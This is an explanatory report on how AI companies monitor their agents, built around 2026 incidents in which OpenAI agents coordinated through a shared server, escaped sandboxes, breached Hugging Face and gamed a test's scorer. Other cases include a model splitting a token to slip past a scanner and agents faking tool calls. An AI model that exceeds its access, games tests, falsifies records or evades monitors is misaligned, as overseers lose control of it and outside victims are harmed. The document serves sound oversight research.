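Charnock and colleagues write that developers do not currently disclose what fraction of internal agent activity they monitor. They also cite OpenAI's figure of less than 0.1 percent of traffic outside monitoring coverage. Both statements can be true because OpenAI's figure is for coding traffic alone. If coding makes up 70 percent of a company's internal agent activity, and the company monitors 99.9 percent of that and nothing else, it monitors about 70 percent of the total.

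OpenAI has published a coverage figure, so the claim is fair only as a description of total coverage. OpenAI's figure is a good example of why the total matters. A useful disclosure would list every kind of work that agents do, the amount of each, and the share of each that the company monitors. It would also have to explain how the company counts traffic, since one long session can contain far more activity than a hundred short ones.

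Charnock and colleagues want outsiders to check such figures through embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators could send test activity through the live monitoring to see whether it arrives, and examine the rules for which agents get the stronger monitors. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such assessments. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every three months, because companies change their monitoring so often that findings quickly go out of date.

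### Records that grew later

Even a company that discloses its coverage can only report the incidents it has found so far. On 1 July 2026, the public records of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contained none of the breaches in this table, although at least one event in every row had already happened:

| Breach | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
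| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic model, fourth incident | January 2026 | August | September |
| Google model, three companies | May 2026 | End of July | 18 September |
| OpenAI model, Medicare statistics portal | 18 June 2026 | Mid-August | 24 September |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that routine monitoring had not exposed. Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity evaluations two days after OpenAI announced, on 21 July, that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and it found all three incidents within a day. The evidence had been in Anthropic's transcripts for up to three months, but nobody had looked for it.

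Google learned of its model's breaches from Irregular, the security firm that had run the tests and also the Anthropic evaluations. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google told the three companies but saw no need to disclose the breaches publicly, because the model had not damaged the companies. Google confirmed the breaches only after the Wall Street Journal reported them.

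An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity after the Hugging Face incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It then waited until 10 September, 84 days after the breach, to email the responsible agency's public inbox. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation first, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records.

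The victims could have provided a second, independent count, but the two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not detected the intrusions. Australia's prime minister said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach there. Because neither the developer's monitoring nor these victims found anything, capture-recapture gives no estimate.

Anthropic's first review, which examined 141,006 evaluation runs, was also incomplete. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that the company had not said whether the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic had found a fourth, from January, while gathering transcripts for METR in August. It was in a set of runs with internet access that the first review had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It used software to pick out 9.2 million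 with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

This is much better evidence than the first review because the search was broad and Anthropic could test it on known cases. But there were only four of those, and a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. All four also occurred in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same partner, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search. A transcript with no sign of internet access would not have reached the second stage, whatever else the agent had done.

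Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that can block actions in real time reliably caught them. A new set of offline monitors would have missed the breach by Claude Mythos 5, the incident that worries Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the model was in a simulation and nobody would suffer real harm. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight in any of the incidents, so an agent can mislead a monitor without trying to.

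Delays of this length make the most recent part of any record the least reliable. Suppose a company suffers one breach a month and takes three months to discover each. Its record for the latest three months will always be empty. If breaches double in October, the company will not see the increase until January.

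## Why was the coordination of OpenAI's agents in 2026 not stopped earlier?

OpenAI's agents left messages for one another for almost ten weeks before the company discovered on 20 July 2026 that some of them had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of this activity at least three times before the break-in.

The main sources are two reports published on 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's technical account of events from April to July. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what its three investigators found in six days working at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded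 the company's safeguards and its own investigation from the scope of their work. Almost everything known about what OpenAI's staff noticed, and when, therefore comes from OpenAI.

### Three warnings

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to limit their access to the internet and to other systems. Many of the agents could reach a shared server to install software, which ran a program called Artifactory. The first file that OpenAI knows an agent wrote to this server dates from 20 April. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

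The next day other agents found such notes and began adding their own. They needed no special access, because OpenAI had given them all the same login. An examiner who read the first note would probably have seen an agent trying to do its job.

By 26 May agents were using the server to reach the internet, partly with information from the message board. Around that time an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. OpenAI doesn't say which team it was or what it did next.

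The second warning came a month later, during a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. On 26 June, agents in this test gained administrator rights over the server. The next day, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

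Agents kept using the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down, withdrew the agents' login, closed the flaw and set up a replacement server without the old messages. Tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at that point about the message board or what the communication meant.

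### A new board and an attack

Agents had a new message board by 8 July. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. Replacing the server had deleted the messages, but the model retained what it had learned from using them.

Wijk and colleagues traced the main board to one agent, which had concluded that its task was impossible and asked whether anyone had an idea. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

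The agents divided the work. The one that had started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer became a coordinator. While the coordinator was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that it originated. Some agents ran experiments whose results would help the others, even though this was likely to ruin their own chances in the test.

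Most of the agents that joined the attack did so to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score on tasks they couldn't solve. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which (22 percent) no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join the board.

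Participation in the attack rose quickly. Early on 11 July an agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, and other agents soon stopped what they were doing and helped. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined. A sample taken on 10 July would have been a poor guide to what the same agents did a day later.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

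OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident because agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity on those systems. Agents read 956 stored secrets about two hours and forty minutes later, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the incident.

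If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of the attack only from the victim, Hugging Face. Hugging Face would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI eventually, because its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's server.

### How much did the investigators see?

The figures of 1,200 and 700 agents depend on how many of the relevant transcripts Wijk and colleagues had. On their first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out what was missing, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and they found only three of these in their transcripts.

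OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six of the fifteen. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for matches that the search had missed, the transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. The people who began with those transcripts lacked the rest, even though they knew that an attack had happened and had the company's help.

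For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it found with a simple search for agents that had used the main board. The researchers already had some of these, and the total came to about 1,300. They then drew another 100 messages at random. They found both the agent and the exact action for 93 messages and only the agent for six, while one remained unexplained.

A sample of 100 messages is enough to show whether a large share of the messages is missing, because a share of 70 percent, or even 10, would show up quickly. With one failure in 100, the share written by agents outside the set is below 4.7 percent with 95 percent confidence. This sample alone therefore doesn't quite support the researchers' claim that their agents account for "well over 95%" of the activity. They estimate that the transcripts contain a bit over 90 percent of the activity, because parts of many transcripts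 are missing.

The check applies only to the main board. Agents also communicated elsewhere, and the researchers did not closely examine OpenAI's estimate that the main board carried at least 95 percent of the unauthorised messages sent through the server. They saw only one transcript from before the server was replaced in July, so they could say little about the earlier boards. Agents had also altered small parts of some records, and the researchers can't rule out other changes that they missed.

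AI agents did most of the reading, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. The agents doing the reading made errors that took Wijk and colleagues some time to catch, and the researchers can't rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' report. They say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions without a note saying so. They also admit that they tried not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their findings.

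### Would a random sample have found the board?

Wijk and colleagues say only that the July tests involved tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000, the 1,200 on the board were 4 percent of them, and a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had a 98 percent chance of including at least one of theirs (1 − 0.96^100).

An examiner would probably have recognised what the agents were doing, because they wrote openly about their coordination, unlike the agents in some collusion experiments. One wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the board. The agents often reasoned about getting past automatic checks but seldom about hiding from people. One participant's transcript would have led the examiner to the board, which held all the other participants' messages.

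If the company instead drew its 100 transcripts from everything its agents do, say 30 million sessions, the same 1,200 participants would be one in 25,000, and the chance of picking at least one would fall to 0.4 percent.

| Where the transcripts come from | Share on the board | Chance that 100 include a participant | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The July tests (30,000 agents assumed) | 4% | 98% | 74 |
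| All sessions (30 million assumed) | 0.004% | 0.4% | About 75,000 |
| Staff's coding sessions only | None | 0% | No number is enough |

The last row is closest to OpenAI's actual position, because its monitor for coding agents did not cover these tests.

The 98 percent chance also applies only after the board had grown. Three hours after the first message, when 53 agents had posted, the chance would have been 16 percent, assuming that all 30,000 agents were already running. In May it was probably much lower. The first board's users were agents in training, and OpenAI has since reviewed millions of training and test runs. If 50 agents in 5 million runs had used that board, the chance of finding at least one of them in 100 random transcripts would have been 0.1 percent.

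An examiner who suspected that hopeless tasks lead to cheating could have improved the chance of finding a participant by sampling only agents with unsolved tasks. If participants were spread over the tasks in the same way as the discussion on the board, 93 percent of them were working on the 22 percent of tasks that were unsolved. About one in six agents with an unsolved task would then have been on the board, and a random sample of ten transcripts from agents with unsolved tasks would have had an 84 percent chance of including at least one participant.

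### A flat rate with rising severity

Someone with the right transcripts could still have missed the rise in serious cases if they had only counted the total. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from one of the training runs that produced the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat during the run, but the more serious forms, such as passing other agents data they were not supposed to have, rose sharply.

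Serious cases can multiply while the total barely changes if they are a small part of it. Suppose that 1,000 in every million runs contain unauthorised communication, most of it harmless notes, and that agents share forbidden data in five of those runs. If the five become 50 and everything else stays the same, serious cases increase tenfold, but the total rises only 4.5 percent, from 1,000 to 1,045. Chance alone can easily move a count of 1,000 by 6 percent, so a manager watching only the total would have no reason to look further.

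To see the change, OpenAI would have had to grade the cases by severity during training and decide in advance that sharing data was worse than leaving a note. It made its measurement in hindsight, after improving its methods for finding this kind of behaviour, and has reported it for only one run.

Cheating on tasks became more common over the training runs that led to the research model. In one of those runs, agents also increasingly searched the systems around them for tools they were not meant to use. Sometimes this earned them a reward, which made them more likely to do it again. OpenAI could have noticed these trends without knowing about the message board, but it would not have learned from them that agents were working together.

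OpenAI believes that the communication itself grew out of legitimate training. It teaches its models to cooperate through an official tool. When that tool was unavailable during training, agents in rare cases improvised their own channels, and training then reinforced this behaviour.

### Why the warnings had so little effect

OpenAI says its monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on internal coding rather than research work such as training and tests. This is probably the main reason it reports no alert between 8 July, when the agents set up their new board, and 19 July. In that time, the agents sent tens of thousands of messages and discussed them openly in their reasoning, which nobody was routinely checking.

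People at OpenAI had seen some of the activity in May, in June and on 5 July, so poor coverage can't explain why they didn't act earlier. They may have misjudged what they saw. The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using the server as a message board, but they seem to have missed that any agent that found a way out could now tell the rest.

This mistake was easier to make because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, which gives suspicious network activity during the test an obvious innocent explanation. "Bandits" served as a similar explanation in the newspapers that Fall read in South Vietnam. OpenAI does not say how many such alerts the same staff dealt with or how many were harmless, and outsiders would need both numbers to judge the decision of 27 June fairly.

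OpenAI's repairs in early July suggest the same misjudgement. It treated the outage as a break-in through a software flaw, closed the flaw and reported it to the software's developer. This might have been enough to stop a single agent that had found the flaw by chance, but the model had learned in training to look for other agents, and the repairs delayed it by about a day.

The leaders who dealt with the outage also did not know about the message board, although the staff on call had known about it eight days earlier, on 27 June. If the leaders had known that agents had been exchanging messages since May, they would have had good reason to ask, before letting the tests resume, what else the agents might try. OpenAI says that behaviour of this kind does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It is now drawing up rules on what staff must escalate and who decides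 whether to stop a run.

For the weeks up to 7 July, poor escalation is the most convincing explanation, because OpenAI already had the information and could have acted on it without new monitoring. For the next twelve days, the lack of coverage matters more. Bad luck in choosing transcripts explains very little, since the company wasn't sampling these tests.

A different decision on 27 June might not have prevented the attack. Stopping that run would not have changed the research model, which had already acquired its habits and which OpenAI was using in other tests. OpenAI would also have had to keep the model away from shared systems until somebody understood what it was doing.

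The agents could also have raised the alarm. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back from parts of it. But when Wijk and colleagues had all the agents' transcripts searched, they found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job, and others that they had no way to do it. Agents that objected to something sometimes complained on the message board instead.

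### Would the present monitoring have stopped it?

OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a test in which the company replayed the recorded activity, and the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the point at which the agents had escaped their sandbox.

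This is OpenAI's own result, and Wijk and colleagues could not examine the new safeguards under their agreement. OpenAI also expanded the system in response to this incident, so the replay tested it on a case that its designers knew well. Anthropic's search for past break-ins has the same weakness.

The timing suggests that the escape, rather than the coordination, would have triggered the alarm. The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. If OpenAI counts that as the breach, an alarm 30 hours earlier would have come on the evening of 9 July, nearly a day after the first message on the main board.

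Staff would also have had to act on the alert. The run continued after an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, and that change may matter more than the extra hours of warning. In September, according to Business Today, the system flagged a model's unauthorised access to the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. This is better evidence than the replay because the case was new, although the information again comes from OpenAI and the case did not involve a group of agents.

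Outside commentators have been harsher than the company. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the test. That is fair for the days of the attack, but alerts on 27 June and 5 July did reach responders. The evidence better supports the judgement in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

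David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency until he resigned, blames the company's culture. He argues that it deals with safety problems only once they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. His examples include the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a mechanism for shutting down an agent failed. OpenAI's response in early July fits his description, since the company fixed the flaw it had found and resumed testing within two days.

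OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its report doesn't include what staff wrote about those signals at the time, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone argued for stopping the agents.

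## Which methods find organised misbehaviour that random sampling misses?

In the July tests, an examiner who read only the transcripts of agents with unsolved tasks would probably have found the message board within ten transcripts. A company can target its reading in the same way whenever it has some idea where misbehaviour is likely. It can also look for what the members of a group have in common, read actions in sequence, or compare one set of agents with another.

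### Reading more where the risk is higher

Suppose a company has 1 million sessions, 10 of them bad, and can review 10,000. If it picks those 10,000 uniformly at random, each session has a 1 percent chance of selection, and the company has a 9.6 percent chance of picking at least one bad session (1 − 0.99^10).

Now suppose the company is more suspicious of 10,000 of the sessions, perhaps because the agents in them had administrator rights, and nine of the ten bad sessions are among these. The 10,000 sessions form a stratum, a part of the population sampled at a separate rate. If the company does half its reviews there, it reads every second session in the stratum, and its chance of finding at least one bad session rises to 99.8 percent (1 − 0.5^9). The chance of reading two or more, which examiners may need to notice a link, rises from 0.4 to 98 percent.

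If the company's suspicion is wrong and all ten bad sessions lie elsewhere, the same plan does worse than uniform sampling:

| Reviews in the stratum | Reviews elsewhere | Chance of a find if nine of the ten are in the stratum | Chance of a find if all ten are elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (uniform) | 9,900 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 87% | 7.8% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 99.8% | 4.9% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 1.0% |
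| 10,000 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

If the company is right about which stratum contains the misbehaviour, raising that stratum's share from half the reviews to all of them gains almost nothing. If it is wrong and reviews only that stratum, it will find nothing and never learn why. The company should therefore always use some of its reviews on random picks from everything else. Even if 5,000 such picks are all clean, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 600 bad sessions there, compared with 300 after 9,900 clean picks.

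Agents may also be able to leave the high-risk stratum. Charnock and colleagues describe a flaw that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring, where changing a single setting made an agent's traffic appear to come from a different program and greatly reduced the chance that anyone would monitor it. In the example, a session that lost its high-risk label would have a 0.5 percent chance of selection instead of 50 percent. One agent that discovered the trick could tell the rest. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems, but agents that work on those systems every day may acquire that knowledge.

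Unequal sampling also distorts the incident rate. With half its reviews in the stratum, the company finds 4.5 bad sessions on average. That is 45 per 100,000 reviews, although the true rate is 1 per 100,000. To correct this, examiners divide each finding by its chance of selection. A bad session in the stratum had a chance of one in two and counts as 2, while one from elsewhere had a chance of one in 198 and counts as 198. The average estimate is then

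9 × (1/2) × 2 + 1 × (1/198) × 198 = 10

which is the true number. This is called inverse probability weighting, and the IRS needs it too, because its random audits deliberately include extra high earners.

The estimate is correct on average, but any single estimate can be far off. Usually the company misses the tenth session and estimates about nine. About once in 200 samples it finds that session, and the estimate jumps to about 207. The standard deviation is 14 sessions, compared with 31 for uniform sampling. Weighting cannot correct for sessions that had no chance of selection, so the company needs its random picks to estimate the rate as well.

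### Following what the members share

A group of agents needs somewhere to leave messages, and often an account or a route to the outside. The alerts OpenAI received in June and July 2026 came from monitoring its network and the shared server, not from reading transcripts. Thousands of agents used the server, so monitoring it covered all of them, including those whose transcripts would not have been sampled.

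Investigators can also link records from different places that contain the same identifier. OpenAI and Hugging Face did this on 20 July and concluded that they were probably investigating the same intrusion. Both companies' records contained the stolen credentials, the name of OpenAI's server, and an account at a third company where the agents kept files. Coincidence could have explained one match, but probably not all three.

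A company can link its own records instead of comparing transcripts in pairs. If a server's log shows which run wrote each file and which runs read it, software can list every file that passed between two unrelated runs. The work grows with the length of the log instead of the number of possible pairs. Because the software checks every entry, finding a pair doesn't depend on sampling both transcripts.

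This works only if the log records which agent took each action. OpenAI's agents all had the same login, so a log that recorded only logins would have shown all their activity as coming from one user.

A search for one kind of message may also miss the next kind. On the first board, agents wrote their notes in files. After OpenAI rebuilt the server, agents put messages in folder names, which a search of file contents would have missed. A broader rule, such as flagging any agent that writes to a server it needs only for downloads, would have covered both. Agents had also exchanged messages on a second server in June, so watching only the busiest server would not have been enough.

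Investigators can use records from shared systems to check whether transcripts are accurate. Charnock and colleagues report that faked tool calls affected about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR and Redwood Research reviewed, so the recorded commands did not match what the agents had done. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors see. An investigator could compare transcripts with network records that the agents couldn't reach, but agents that control a server may be able to change its logs too.

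OpenAI is now collecting the same basic data on networks and access rights across its research systems. It is also adding tripwires, which might include a fake password that no legitimate program would need to use. A tripwire causes few false alarms, but it catches only agents that trigger it. Copies of one model might also make matching choices without exchanging anything, so there would be no link between them to find.

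### Reading actions in sequence

A single step in a plan can be weak evidence of misbehaviour. Suppose one session in 10,000 involves misbehaviour, and a certain step is twice as common in those sessions as in honest ones. Seeing the step raises the chance of misbehaviour from 0.01 to 0.02 percent, too little to justify an alert. Ten such steps multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, and raise the chance to about 9 percent. This assumes that honest agents take the steps independently. If the ten steps are all part of an ordinary repair job, they raise the chance much less.

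OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company moved from checking single actions to monitoring whole sessions. It had given a small number of staff a model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked it because its command contained an access token. The model then split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never detected a complete token.

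In another task, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The instructions for the public benchmark in the task said to post them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, found one and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point.

OpenAI withdrew the model and built a monitor that follows the session as it develops and looks for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the work and let the user decide whether to continue. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

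One of the misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop, but it timed out. In another, the model connected to other running machines without a good reason and tried to reach some that belonged to other employees. That might well be minor in a single session, but it could be an important early sign if it came from a group looking for places to meet.

It is hard to say how much better the new monitor is, because OpenAI gives no catch rate and the model didn't always repeat its misbehaviour in the replays. thezvi objects that OpenAI doesn't explain why the earlier system detected the behaviour only afterwards, or how the new one will catch unexpected behaviour. thezvi also points out that models have mostly escaped to report a finished task, so people hear about those escapes. Escapes for other purposes may go unnoticed.

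The post appeared on 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. In it, OpenAI reported seeing no serious circumvention of safeguards since it restored access to the model several weeks earlier. That may have been accurate, because the statement covered one model in everyday internal use and the attack happened during tests.

Checks on single actions are still useful, because some actions, such as breaking into a server, look dangerous even when viewed without the steps before them. OpenAI's coding product has a mode in which a second model reviews commands that need special permission before they run. In preliminary experiments on runs from the Hugging Face incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

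A monitor that reads each session in full can still miss a plan divided among several agents. If ten agents each take one step of a ten-step plan, the chance of misbehaviour in each session is still only 0.02 percent. To detect the plan, the monitor has to link the steps across sessions through something that connects them, such as a shared file or account.

### Comparing groups of agents

Most monitors look for kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has already described. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example of what this can miss. A coding agent that was supposed to fix a software fault instead looked up the official fix in the project's version history. When the researchers showed this action to Claude Opus 4.6, it called the action "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem immediately once they told it about the trick.

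Their tool, Hodoscope, has no list of forbidden behaviour. It looks for actions that are more common in one group of agents than in others, and leaves a person to decide whether they are wrong. It works in five steps:

1. Split each transcript into single actions, such as one command and its result.
2. Have a language model describe each action in two short lines, covering what the agent did and why, without names from the particular project.
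3. Convert the descriptions into numbers and place them on a flat map, where similar actions lie close together.
4. For each group, measure how densely its actions fill each part of the map, and subtract the average density of the other groups.
5. Show a person actions from the areas with the largest differences, while avoiding actions close to those already shown.

If a small area holds 8 percent of one model's actions and an average of 1 percent of the other models' actions, the area stands out by 7 percentage points. The last step multiplies a weight based on this difference by the distance to the nearest action already chosen. Without the distance term, the reviewer might see the same trick twenty times.

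Zhong and colleagues tried the tool on three sets of coding tasks. In Commit0, agents had to rewrite code that had been removed from a project, but the originals were still in the version history. ImpossibleBench contains tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The third set consisted of runs on the SWE-bench test, where a model called iQuest could find the official fixes. The table shows how many actions a reviewer had to read, on average, before reaching the first clear case:

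| Test bed | Comparison | Share of target group's actions that were clear cases | Hodoscope | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | MiniMax-M2.5 with 14 other models | 17.3% | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | GPT-5 on impossible tasks with GPT-5 on the original tasks | 1.1% | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | iQuest with four other models | 3.3% | 3 | 29 |

The tool therefore reduced the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23. Nobody had reported the flaw in Commit0 before. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the old versions, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50 to 18.8 percent, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

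The comparison between groups explains only part of the saving. When Zhong and colleagues left it out and just favoured crowded areas of the map, the first case came at position 1 in Commit0 and 4 in SWE-bench, almost as early as before. The comparison made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where it moved the first case from position 62 to 4. The counts also start from the group that contained the misbehaviour, so a reviewer who didn't know which of the 15 models in Commit0 to suspect might have had to read one action from each, which is still very little work.

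The main uncertainty is how well the tool detects rare misbehaviour. Even in the hardest test, more than one action in a hundred was a clear case, and uniform sampling found one after 91 actions. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that if 10 sessions in a million are bad, their actions may be too few to form a visible cluster. Comparing groups also doesn't reveal misbehaviour that is equally common in all of them, so the choice of groups matters. At OpenAI, comparing agents on solved and unsolved tasks might have exposed the message board, because the discussion was mostly about unsolved tasks.

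A plan made up of ordinary steps would also be hard to see, because Hodoscope places each action on the map separately. The descriptions leave out file names so that similar actions look alike, but a file name may be the only thing connecting two members of a group.

The cost is modest, at about $35 to process 11,855 actions, or 0.3 cents each. At that price, a company with 10 million sessions of 50 actions each would pay about $1.5 million. Cheaper language models gave similar results.

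A company can also give what it finds to its ordinary monitors, but this doesn't always help. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the monitors' instructions. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.68. But GPT-5.4-mini, a much stronger monitor, caught only 58 percent of cheating, down from 86 percent, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The examples may have drawn its attention away from other forms of cheating.

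### Planting known cases

A company can estimate how much its monitoring misses by planting cases of misbehaviour and counting how many the monitor catches. If the monitor finds 45 of 50, its sensitivity to such cases is about 90 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 78 to 97. Finding all 50 would put the miss rate below about 6 percent, by the rule of three. To show a miss rate below 1 percent, the company would have to plant about 300 cases and find every one.

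Planted cases measure how well a monitor catches real misbehaviour only if they resemble it. They are often easier to find than real cases, because people can plant only what they have thought of, and the monitor's developers have usually thought of the same things. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of familiar kinds of misbehaviour and 10 percent of unfamiliar ones. If every planted case is familiar but four in five real cases are unfamiliar, the test gives a sensitivity of 90 percent when the true figure is 26 percent.

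Planted cases may also lack any attempt to deceive the monitor. Charnock and colleagues report that METR reliably fooled Anthropic's monitors with basic jailbreaks, even when it had warned them about the attack. Jailbreaks are pieces of text that get a model to ignore its instructions. A test set without them would have missed this weakness. But planted cases can also be unrealistically difficult. Anthropic said this of the test in which a model rewrote its cheats after reading the monitor's reasoning.

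To measure the chance of finding a group, a company has to plant whole groups, for example several runs that pass harmless notes through a shared server. Each group counts as one observation, however many runs it contains. If the company plants 20 groups and finds them all, it can be 95 percent confident that its system sensitivity (S) for groups of that kind is at least 86 percent. The people who handle alerts shouldn't know about the test, because it should also show whether they act on the alerts.

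Planting a group on a live server is risky because the planted conversation might start a real one. OpenAI's first message board grew because agents came across other agents' notes. The company could instead use an isolated copy of the server, or add the planted runs only to the records that the monitor reads. The second option is safer, but it doesn't test the alarms on the network.

### Examining everything

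A company could have software examine every transcript instead of choosing a sample, but false alerts could far outnumber true ones. If 10 of 10 million transcripts show misbehaviour, a monitor that catches all 10 but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest will produce about 10,000 false alerts.

Checking the alerts at 15 minutes each takes about 2,500 hours, somewhat more than a year's work for one person. A large AI company can afford that. The greater danger is that a reviewer who has dismissed 1,000 false alerts in a row will also dismiss a real one.

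The false-alarm rate can be much lower than this. Ten million sessions would produce at most 500 moderate alerts at the rate of OpenAI's monitor for coding agents. But a company can reduce alerts by raising the threshold, and it will miss more genuine cases as a result. A low number of alerts is reassuring only if the monitor still flags planted cases for reviewers.

Companies usually deal with false alarms by triage, in which each stage passes a smaller number of cases to a more careful one. Suppose a stronger monitor reads everything the first one flagged, recognises 90 percent of the true cases and wrongly keeps 1 percent of the false ones:

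| Stage | Sessions examined | True cases passed on | False alerts passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitor | 10,000,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Stronger monitor | 10,010 | 9 | 100 |
| People | 109 | – | – |

People now have about 27 hours of work, and one alert in 12 is genuine. The second stage misses one real case, and it would miss more if it had the same weaknesses as the first.

Charnock and colleagues say that developers in 2026 commonly apply cheap monitors broadly and keep the strongest for activity they consider risky, because using the best monitor on everything would cost too much. They warn that the rules for choosing a monitor may mistakenly send dangerous activity to a weak one, and that a later filter may discard a correct flag before anyone reads it. A company can check for both errors by regularly sending its best reviewers a random sample of cases that were rated low-risk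 or discarded.

Close reading is expensive even when AI does it. METR and Redwood Research's analysis of about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident cost roughly $400,000 in AI use, or about $300 per transcript. At that price, reading the 10,010 flagged sessions would cost about $3 million, and reading all 10 million would cost about $3 billion. Routine monitoring is far cheaper because most transcripts are shorter and are read less closely.

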